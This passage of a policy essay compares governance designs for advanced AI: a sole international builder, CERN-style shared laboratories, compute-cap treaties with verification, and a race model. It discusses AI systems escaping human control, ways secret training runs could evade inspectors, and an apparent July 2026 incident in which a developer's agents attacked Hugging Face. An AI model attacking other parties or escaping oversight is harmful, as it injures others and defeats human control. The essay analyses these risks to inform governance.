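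Commanding the laboratory would also give the military authority over decisions that have little to do with using a model, such as when to pause training, what counts as a dangerous ability and whether to dismiss a safety inspector. In the day-45 case, the military could ask for the model after training if it were only a customer, and the licensing board could refuse. If it commanded the laboratory, it could order the engineers to finish the run and keep the result secret.

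## Does a CERN for AI need a monopoly?

CERN has had the world's most powerful particle collider since 2009, though no law stops other countries from building a bigger one. Most plans for a "CERN for AI" would likewise let companies train their own models, so these plans are a good test of how much of the safety case for a single project depends on exclusivity.

### CERN's founding treaty

European physicists wanted a shared laboratory after the Second World War partly because their countries could not afford separate ones. The French physicist Louis de Broglie suggested in a message to a 1949 conference in Lausanne that a joint laboratory could take on work too large and expensive for national ones. Kowarski reprints the message in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. Ten countries agreed in February 1952 to plan the laboratory, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation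 for Nuclear Research*, and the United Kingdom signed the founding treaty with them in July 1953.

That treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), confines the organisation to "pure scientific and fundamental" research. CERN may not do work for military requirements. It must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so an army can use them but has the same access as everyone else.

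Governments control CERN jointly through its Council, where each member state has one vote, although richer countries pay more. Most decisions need a simple majority. Approving a new programme, or appointing or dismissing a director-general, requires two-thirds of all members, and admitting another country requires unanimity. With twelve members, as at CERN's founding, any five could block a new accelerator, however little they contributed. In Intelsat, where votes depended on investment, five small countries had almost no say.

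CERN's staff are not allowed to take instructions from any government. But the Council approves the programmes and the budget, so the rule protects daily work more than strategy.

CERN's convention doesn't stop anyone else from building an accelerator. It even requires CERN to cooperate with laboratories in its member states and avoid duplicating their research, which implies that those laboratories will keep operating.

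### Cost and prohibition

CERN had rivals for most of its history. In 1960, months after CERN's first large accelerator started up, Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States switched on a slightly more powerful one. Another American machine, the Tevatron, held the energy record for more than two decades until CERN's Large Hadron Collider passed it. The Large Hadron Collider is unique because CERN's competitors decided not to fund a better machine. The United States began building a collider designed for nearly three times the energy, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the estimated cost had risen above $10 billion.

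Hausenloy and colleagues nevertheless treat CERN as a precedent for MAGIC's legal monopoly. They write in a footnote that large scientific collaborations keep control of some technologies by concentrating resources in one place, and that CERN has exclusive access to its own facilities. They also cite ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, which they think is too expensive and complex for any single nation to replicate.

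In both examples, an organisation controls its own machine. MAGIC would also control whether anyone else could have one. Heim estimates that AI has about thirty potential developers, so cost could not keep rivals out as it does in the two examples, and MAGIC would need a ban to do so.

CERN can also be open because a paper on the Higgs boson doesn't give its readers a collider, whereas publishing a model's weights would give away the model. MAGIC would therefore have to give up CERN's openness as well as its tolerance of rivals, which would leave the two with little in common beyond their size and international membership. A legal monopoly may still be justified, but CERN's history isn't a reason to create one.

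### The European plan

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published the most detailed European plan, in two parts. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues build on a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, to pool Europe's AI resources as CERN does for physics. They want Europe to have its own advanced models, and they think private companies copy one another's methods and neglect those most likely to make AI trustworthy. Their proposed laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as designing systems that provably stay within set limits.

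They put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. Their worked example comes to €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia superchips | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

This is a huge sum for public research, but it would not make the laboratory dominant. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the second part of the plan, sets out how the institution would work and acknowledges that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

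They borrow much of its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Programme directors would get five to seven years and wide freedom to hire and award grants. It would be acceptable for nine in ten programmes to fail if the tenth had a large enough effect. At least a quarter of the computing and staff budget would go to foundational work such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

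The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It could take money from companies as well as governments, pay competitive salaries, and start quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, although it later struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

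Article 187 concerns the EU's own research programmes. It does not empower a Joint Undertaking to forbid anyone else's research, so making this laboratory the sole builder would require separate legislation.

### Who would control the laboratory?

A board of government representatives would direct the laboratory. The first members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Voting power would depend partly on investment, unlike at CERN, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Some strategic decisions could also need a supermajority of the founding members, a double test that MacAskill's draft treaty lacks. Other countries could become partial members, which would pay less and have no access to the most sensitive work. Companies could advise but not vote.

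Two expert boards would advise the governments. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory kept to its purpose and publish parts of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and releases and audit the laboratory's safety measures. Neither would answer to the executive director, which is a strength. But the government board would choose their first members and approve or appoint later ones, and it could also replace the director. Petropoulos and colleagues propose no formal external oversight of the government board.

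The experts and the laboratory would therefore be under the same control. If the dangerous discovery on day 45 happened in this laboratory, the Scaling and Deployment Board could recommend a halt, but the director or the governments would decide whether to stop.

Most rules would come from outside the laboratory, which would have to obey the EU's AI Act like any other developer. It would write its own safety and security framework, following the code of practice under the Act. This is a clear improvement on MAGIC, which would adjust the limit on its own rivals.

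However, the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission would also help pay for the laboratory and might have a tie-breaking seat on its board. Officials who had championed a €30 billion project might be slow to fine it. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, so it might not cover a dangerous model that the laboratory never released. An evaluator with no stake in the laboratory would be a better judge of both the models the Act covers and those it exempts.

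Juijn and colleagues also propose a unit to collect companies' reports of AI incidents and warn governments. They would keep it separate from regulators so that companies would feel free to report. But they would put it inside the laboratory, and companies might hesitate to describe their weaknesses to a competitor.

Access to a model would depend on how dangerous it was. The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models and license riskier ones to vetted companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and sell access to them. The government board would approve major releases.

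The plan has no equivalent of CERN's ban on military work, and no rule about which government requests the laboratory should refuse. Juijn and colleagues suggest programmes for automated cyber defence and intelligence gathering, which they describe as defensive. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that advances in cybersecurity could also help attackers, and would move such work to secure in-house teams. That would keep it from outsiders, but the most likely customers for an offensive version are the governments on the board. The AI Act would not help, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

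A clause like CERN's would be easy to write but hard to apply, because a model that can find a flaw in a power station's software for an engineer to fix can also find one for a military officer to exploit.

The benefits would be shared. Juijn and colleagues favour a shareholder system that helps smaller countries while rewarding larger investors, though they give no formula. The laboratory could reinvest its income or use it to reduce what taxpayers pay. Companies that funded a programme could receive part of the intellectual property.

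Petropoulos and colleagues expect that selling access to the most dangerous models could bring in more than the research costs. The board would decide whether to release those models and whether to share any surplus among its members, so it would have a financial incentive to approve them. This conflict of interest would be milder than in a monopoly, because customers could go elsewhere and rivals would have a reason to point out unsafe products.

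### Shared computers and a safety laboratory

Some proposals would leave out the large in-house models. In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give American researchers and students computing power, data and training. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later. NAIRR's users choose their own projects, subject to review, so it spreads the ability to build AI across many groups. On that budget, few of them could train a model close to the leading ones.

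LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets, petitioned in 2023 for an international supercomputing facility with 100,000 advanced chips to train open-source models. This would give outside scientists models worth studying, but nobody could recall the weights if a model turned out to be dangerous.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, outlines a laboratory that would do only safety research. This AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models made by others. It would not add a competitor in AI development, but it would depend on companies' willingness to share models they regard as trade secrets. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their attention.

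| Power | European plan | NAIRR | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | AI Act, plus the laboratory's own framework | Existing law, plus conditions for using the computers | Existing law |
| Building | The laboratory, alongside companies | Many separate users | Mostly companies |
| Use | Government board approves major releases | Mostly the researchers | Companies decide what to share |
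| Benefit-holding | Members, with some rights for companies | Mostly the researchers and their institutions | Companies keep their models; the project shares its findings |

None of these three designs includes a monopoly. The safety laboratory has the least power and the least reason to hide bad news about a model.

### What the EU has built

As of December 2026, the EU has several parts of the European plan but no institution that combines them. The closest in purpose is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025. RAISE is a virtual institute that pools computing, data, researchers and funding. It supports both AI research and the use of AI in other sciences.

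The pilot received €107 million, and the Commission also set aside €600 million to give scientists more computing power. Together they come to roughly 2% of the plan's €31.5 billion cost, and neither pays for a central team to train large models.

The EU has invested more in hardware. By October 2025, EuroHPC had selected 19 "AI factories", which offer computing and support to researchers and start-ups. Its largest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 AI processors. The 200,000 superchips in the European plan would contain 400,000 processors of a newer generation.

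AI gigafactories could close that gap. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for these sites, which would each have about 100,000 advanced chips. The Commission wants up to five, and had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. EU governments approved the funding rules in January 2026, but no site had been selected by then, so even the first is probably some way from full operation.

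Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, more than the plan asks for. But separate groups of companies and governments would run them, mostly with private money, and rent out much of the computing power. If the gigafactories are built as planned, Europe would lack a common research programme and someone to direct it more than it would lack chips.

### Safety without exclusivity

A shared facility can do a good deal for safety even while other developers keep building their own models. According to Juijn and colleagues, interpretability research needs large amounts of computing power, which few universities can afford. If a public laboratory found a reliable way to detect deception inside a model, every company could use the method, including those that would never have paid for the research.

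Publication can backfire, though. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that makes a system easier to understand by achieving the same ability with a smaller opaque model. Anyone who applied it to the largest models might make them much more capable. A public laboratory would need to review such results before releasing them, a step CERN rarely has to consider.

Governments would also gain expertise. Officials who judge companies' safety tests benefit from colleagues who have trained large models. Petropoulos and colleagues contrast the UK's AI Safety Institute, which quickly recruited well-known researchers, with the EU AI Office, which struggled to do so. A laboratory with competitive salaries could lend people to regulators, provided they did not assess their employer's rivals.

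Wider access would let outside scientists check more of what companies claim. They could repeat published experiments on open models, and might find problems the developers had missed or not disclosed. For closed models, they would still need the company's permission or a law requiring the company to grant it.

A shared facility cannot stop anyone else's training. Suppose a private company makes the discovery on day 45. The public laboratory could test a copy of the model if the company supplied one, and its staff could explain the danger to a regulator, but only the company or a government could halt the run. If the public laboratory made the discovery, it could stop its own run at once, but a company training a similar model would carry on.

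### Another competitor

If the danger is a race between AI developers, a new public laboratory could make it worse. Petropoulos and colleagues want theirs to eventually be able to push forward the world's most advanced AI systems. If it succeeded, the race would have another developer near the front, backed by governments that had spent billions on catching up. Its published models would also help others catch up.

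Juijn and colleagues reply that Europe should look for different and more trustworthy methods rather than try to beat American companies using the same ones. They also want Europe to set standards that put commercial pressure on everyone else. This is convincing for the foundational programmes, which few companies would see as a threat, but less convincing for the "scaling" programmes, which would train large general-purpose models and could receive much of the remaining three-quarters of the budget.

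The pressure to raise standards would also work only if customers could recognise a safer model and were willing to pay for it. To keep the laboratory from adding much to the race, its charter could bar it from training anything more capable than the best existing models without an outside body's approval. Governments that joined for economic reasons might then see little point in funding it.

### One site or many

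Physicists have to share a collider, but AI researchers can use a distant computer from their desks. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that even MAGIC could consolidate its hardware without moving its scientists to one place. AI research may therefore not need a single campus like CERN's.

Juijn and colleagues give separate arguments for centralising computers and people. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange data at high speed, so spreading them across every member state would waste much of their computing power. They propose one to five computing campuses. EuroHPC spreads its money more thinly, so its sites are smaller. Its spending cap limits an AI factory to about 5,000 superchips, compared with 40,000 at each of the plan's five campuses.

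Petropoulos and colleagues argue for a single talent hub because top researchers are scarce and learn from working near one another, as they do in Silicon Valley. This argument is more debatable, and their own plan would let partner institutions across Europe do most of the open research, with the central site reserved mainly for sensitive work and close collaboration. That seems a sensible compromise, and it would also help persuade governments that want some of the money spent at home.

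The comparison with CERN is weakest on equipment lifespan. CERN's first large accelerator, which started up in 1959, still feeds particles into the Large Hadron Collider. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the governments would have to replace €13 billion of superchips before the first research programmes had finished.

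## Does enforcing a limit on AI training require the enforcer to build?

A shared laboratory like CERN cannot stop anyone else's training run, so a worldwide limit on training needs an enforcer. MAGIC would both enforce the limit and build AI. Two draft treaties would instead start with a ban, without anyone assigned to build AI. The best argument for combining the two jobs comes from a 1946 American proposal for controlling atomic energy.

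### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. General Groves was a member. The committee asked five consultants for a plan: Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. They delivered it that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

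They first looked for a way to make inspection work. Countries would run their own atomic industries and promise not to build bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants agreed unanimously that this would fail, for four main reasons:

1. Making fuel for power and making explosive for bombs involve mostly the same steps. An inspector who visited a uranium mine would have to judge what its owner meant to do with the ore.
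2. Inspectors would fall behind the people they inspected. An operator could hide a new process, and nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle she has never heard of.
3. The work would be vast and dreary. One type of enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. The consultants expected the job to attract the kind of men who had once joined Prohibition squads.
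4. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control all the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors, with fuel leased from the Authority.

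Inspectors would then no longer need to judge anyone's intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues call such a mine a "red light". They add that a secret bomb programme would need so many illegal steps, starting with mining, that nobody could hide all of them.

The same Authority would build, decide who could lease its fuel, and keep reviewing the line between dangerous and safe work. The consultants wanted a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee it, and they wanted to centralise only what security required.

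### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress, explains that Baruch combined the consultants' proposals with his own views. His main addition was that countries that broke the agreement would face sanctions, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had relied more on early warning. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants of their own.

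The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first. Under the American plan, the United States could keep its bombs until a later stage, while other countries would have to open their territory to uranium surveys near the start. The Soviet Union also objected to international ownership of its atomic industry and to losing its veto over sanctions.

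In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The talks ended in November 1949, less than three months after the first Soviet bomb test. Wu criticises the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. Stalin might have rejected any plan, since he had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945.

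Nobody ever set up the Authority, so its failure at the UN is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. There is better evidence about the alternative, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected national atomic industries since the late 1950s without owning them. The consultants thought a similar arrangement was hopeless. The agency now monitors more than 700 declared sites. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined the treaty, cheated and left. But the great majority of the treaty's 191 members have no nuclear weapons, so inspection without ownership has done considerably better than the consultants predicted.

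### Banning and owning

The 1946 plan rests on two claims that are easy to confuse: that a ban on an activity is easier to enforce than rules for a permitted one, and that the enforcer must own whatever activity remains legal. The table compares four arrangements.

| Who may do the dangerous work | What inspectors must show about anyone else | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every country, for peaceful purposes | That the work has a forbidden purpose | Intentions are hard to prove |
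| One body that is also the police | That the work exists | The police inspect themselves |
| One operator, with separate police | That the work exists | The operator may know more than the police |
| Nobody | That the work exists | People still want what the ban forbids |

The advantage of a ban is the same in the last three rows. It comes from excluding everyone else, regardless of who is exempt or whether anyone is. A complete ban may even be the easiest to police, because no lawful project would be buying the equipment and hiring the specialists that an illegal one needs.

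Barnard and colleagues therefore gave several other reasons for the Authority to build things. They considered forbidding atomic energy altogether but thought its benefits too valuable. Safe reactors would also need fuel that only dangerous plants could make. For every kilowatt from a safe reactor, a dangerous one would have to generate about one kilowatt, so the Authority's own plants would produce roughly half of all atomic power.

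This is a good reason for somebody to run the dangerous plants, but it doesn't show that the enforcer should. A separate operator could supply the fuel. The consultants also pointed out that an owner can choose mines and processes that are easy to audit, but a regulator could require the same choices as a condition of a licence.

Only their arguments about staff give a reason for the enforcer to do development as well. They thought that an enforcer with no development work of its own would attract poor recruits and soon fail to recognise new dangers. If they were right, the enforcer needs to do some technical work, but not necessarily all the dangerous work in the world.

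### Two treaties that start without a builder

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, also drafted a treaty that begins with only a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and have countries regulate those above 10^21. Governments would report the locations of their large concentrations of chips and would test plans for quickly halting a dangerous training run. The treaty would also forbid anyone to possess or use a system above the cap, so it would outlaw many models that companies now sell.

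The treaty would start without an organization that builds AI, but its members would soon negotiate to create an agency that verified compliance, adjusted the thresholds and researched "highly powerful" AI. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would therefore begin by inspecting others, then do its own research, and eventually judge whether that research was safe enough to continue.

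*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps building out of the enforcer's hands more consistently. It has three limits:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP needs approval and must accept monitoring.

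Companies could keep running their existing models. A Coalition Technical Body would administer the limits, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the body's head. The technical body could exempt work it judged safe, such as medical or self-driving systems, even above 10^24 FLOP. It would own no models. The council could limit chip production or order a country to give up hardware, but the chips would normally remain privately owned.

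### How inspectors would verify the limit

Training and running a model can use the same chips, so inspectors face a version of the problem that worried the consultants in 1946. The MIRI researchers solve part of it by making undeclared chips illegal. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. A larger hidden cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. Verification would then work as follows:

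1. **Find the existing chips.** Each country has 120 days to locate its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it updates every 90 days. Inspectors and intelligence agencies check the register against sales records, power use and satellite images.
2. **Follow the new ones.** Inspectors track each AI chip from the factory to its declared site. This is feasible because very few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.
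3. **Watch how owners use them.** Inspectors, cameras and power measurements help distinguish training from running a model. Slow cables between chips can also prevent large-scale training, which needs much faster connections. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off.
4. **Approve medium-sized runs.** The developer hands over its code and data for review and may use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector must both agree in writing before training starts.
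5. **Search for violations.** Whistleblowers can report through secure channels and receive asylum. If the council agrees to a challenge inspection, the country concerned has 24 hours to let inspectors in.

None of these steps requires the technical body to train a leading model, but they do require a great deal of access. The fifth has a serious weakness, because the council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would still have its spies and satellites, and it would probably treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

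Each council member could also veto the technical body's decisions. If engineers made the dangerous discovery on day 45 of an American run that the agreement allowed, the technical body could order a pause, but on a literal reading the American government could veto it. Keeping the enforcer out of AI development removes its own reason to continue a run, but the governments that control it would still have theirs.

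### Hidden clusters

The inspectors' chance of catching a secret run depends on the run's size. The MIRI researchers calculate that 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table extends that calculation to larger clusters and to 10^26 FLOP, which the largest runs probably passed in 2025.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
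|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal without declaration | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Probably hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

Verification looks promising against a secret attempt to match the largest training runs of 2025. A cheater would need either thousands of chips, which inspectors would probably find, or several years. Verification looks much weaker at enforcing the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a cluster of 1,000 chips, which inspectors might miss, could pass it in less than two weeks.

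The limit on further training is even weaker. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so someone could break that limit with a cluster small enough to keep undeclared. This matters because the weights of many older models are already public.

### Better methods and the ban on research

These estimates also assume that training methods do not improve. If methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match what once took 10^26. The 1,000-chip cluster would then need 12 days instead of three years. Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

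The enforcer could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The MIRI researchers consider that undesirable even if it is possible. They would instead restrict research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread a training run across many small sites.

The United States and China would verify compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Leading AI companies had perhaps 5,000 technical staff in 2025, so watching most of the important ones might be feasible. A few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers could still escape notice.

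A research ban gives the enforcer far more power than a limit on chips does. The enforcer would decide which ideas scientists could pursue, publish or teach, and would keep records of the people most likely to disobey. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, though they expect uncontrolled development to carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Anyone worried mainly about concentrated power should therefore examine an enforcer closely even if it builds nothing.

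The plan also assumes that people can safely keep using existing models, because in August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If models can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask models to do as well as which models they train. The MIRI researchers warn that this would be more invasive and might become impossible.

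### Would an exempt builder be safe?

The MIRI researchers reject exemptions like MAGIC's because, they say, nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human values, including regulators and international bodies. A superintelligence that escaped control would be just as dangerous if it came from a laboratory authorized by treaty.

The comparison with atomic energy fails here because an AI system might pursue aims that nobody chose, and changing its owner would not prevent that. Barnard and colleagues argued that dangerous atomic work would become far less dangerous in international hands because the main danger was rivalry between nations. Uranium has no aims of its own, so the danger depended mostly on who held it and why.

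An exempt builder would also work against the rest of the ban. To make progress, it would develop better training methods, which is the kind of knowledge the enforcer is trying to keep from spreading. If those methods leaked, a hidden cluster could train a more capable model with the same chips.

Defenders of an exempt builder can answer that it would move slowly, study each model and stop when it found something alarming. Researchers may need to work with powerful models to learn how to control them. This answer is reasonable if the dangers appear while people can still correct them. But the MIRI researchers expect some of the hardest problems to appear only once AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a cautious builder might get no useful warning.

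### Would a ban last without one?

But a ban with no lawful outlet may not last. Barnard and colleagues thought that any attempt to suppress scientific curiosity would fail and lead to subversion. With AI, money would also be at stake. Companies would own expensive data centres that they could not use for training, patients might be waiting for medicines that better AI could find, and thousands of researchers would be looking for work. All would have reasons to want the ban lifted, and some would have reasons to break it.

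The MIRI researchers suggest lifting their proposed ban after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems of AI control and experts agree that the methods work. Another possible condition is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. *A Narrow Path* also puts prohibition before building, and Miotti's treaty could lead to a builder too. These plans therefore differ from MAGIC more on when an international builder should start than on whether one should ever exist.

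In the meantime, the agreement would let people keep using today's models and develop specialised ones that fall well short of AGI. Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists. Someone would still have to decide when a specialised system had become too general, and companies would press for lenient decisions.

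A lawful builder would satisfy people who want the benefits of AI, but probably not a government that wants an advantage over its rivals. An international laboratory that shared its results with everyone would not have given Soviet leaders what they wanted from their secret biological weapons programme. The need for a lawful alternative is therefore a good reason to share useful AI and say how the ban could end, but a weaker reason to exempt a builder from the start.

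### How much skill an enforcer needs

The 1946 consultants were right that an ignorant inspector is little use. An AI inspector has to recognise a disguised training run, understand new methods and judge whether a model's abilities are alarming. But regulators can acquire considerable skill without owning what they regulate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

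Access to AI developers' work would give an enforcer much of the knowledge it needed. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical body would see the code and data for every approved run above 10^22 FLOP and could ask for copies of the model during training. It would also develop new monitoring technology, which might attract better scientists than enforcement alone would. The UK's AI Safety Institute recruited well-known researchers without building leading models, and a ban on large training runs would leave many more researchers looking for jobs.

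The inspectors' skills might fade, though. After ten years without large training runs, few of them would have first-hand experience of one, and they would see only approved methods in the runs they inspected. The enforcer might have to test forbidden methods itself to learn what a cheat could achieve. For example, it might find out how capable a model it could train with 10^22 FLOP. The Atomic Development Authority would have studied atomic explosives for a similar reason.

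Such experiments would be a form of building, and their results would be dangerous to publish. But the enforcer could keep them small, sell nothing and delete the models afterwards. It would then have much less to lose from a halt than an organisation whose main purpose was to build AGI. An outside body would still need to approve the experiments, because the enforcer would otherwise be exempting itself from the limit.

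## Does slowing the race require a single builder?

An enforcer could slow every AI developer by holding them all to the same limit. Supporters of a single builder want to slow the race by leaving only one developer in it. A short mathematical model from 2013 helps compare the two approaches.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

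Three more quantities describe the race:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **µ** is the importance of skill compared with risk-taking. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

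In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own safety level, the gain equals the cost:

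s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, each team chooses s = 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, s rises to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

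| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Merging five teams into two makes the race safer, but in this example it helps slightly less than keeping all five and reducing how much they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this enmity, including building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A single builder would end the race in the model, because a lone team would have no reason to cut corners, but it isn't the only way to make the race safer.

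Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The model leaves out a lot by assuming that the first powerful AI settles everything, that all teams dislike losing equally and that no regulator can intervene. It also assumes that a team taking every precaution is certain to succeed, which makes a sole builder look safer than it may be. If nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence, as the MIRI researchers believe, a lone team could be as careful as possible and still cause a disaster.

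### One Western project and its lead

According to Forethought's research note on a single Western project, merging the Western companies would remove their reason to race one another, though teams inside the project might still compete. The merger would also remove some incentives for safety. Companies publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors, and they may build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

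A single project's effect on a race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is well ahead has room to slow down later, so speeding up now could reduce racing. Pooling the West's computing power is one way to speed up. The invented figures below illustrate how the gain could disappear.

| Situation | US reaches AGI in | China reaches AGI in | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
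| Several Western companies | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| The companies pool their computing | 18 months | 30 months | 12 months |
| China pools its computing too | 18 months | 25 months | 7 months |
| Bureaucracy and lost innovation slow the US project | 21 months | 25 months | 4 months |

In the last row, the United States has a shorter lead than it started with, and everyone has three months less to prepare for AGI. China might also try to steal the project's model weights or slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Either would shorten the lead further.

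The order of these effects could easily differ. China might lack the chips to respond, or the American merger might go unusually smoothly. Forethought considers the overall effect unclear, but its best guess is that centralising would intensify the race with China.

### Would a sole builder spend its lead?

MacAskill's main reason for a temporary monopoly is that it would give time to pause once AI systems can do much of the safety research. In Forethought's newsletter edition of his plan, he adds that these systems would not need to be perfectly aligned. He thinks developers could control them or simply pay them if they were only about as capable as people.

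This is a reasonable argument for having a lead, but a lead only makes a pause affordable. Suppose a sole builder is four months ahead of its closest foreign rival when its engineers make the dangerous discovery on day 45. They think they need two months to study it. The project could stop for two months and still be ahead, but its leaders would have several reasons not to:

- They can't be sure of the lead. Intelligence reports might put the rival anywhere between one and seven months behind.
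- They may need the time later. A more capable model will probably pose a worse danger, so it can seem wise to save the lead, and the same reasoning will apply next time.
- They may have won support for the project by promising to beat China. Forethought points out that this could make a pause politically harder even if the lead were longer.

A builder would be more likely to use its lead to pause if an outside body decided when it had to. Before training began, that body could specify which dangerous abilities would trigger a pause. It could then test for them itself and decide when work could resume. The builder's funding could also stay the same during a pause.

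Developers sometimes stop without a lead over competitors or an outside order. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had strong competitors at the time. But it stopped only after its agents had harmed another company, and a sole builder would need to stop before that happened.

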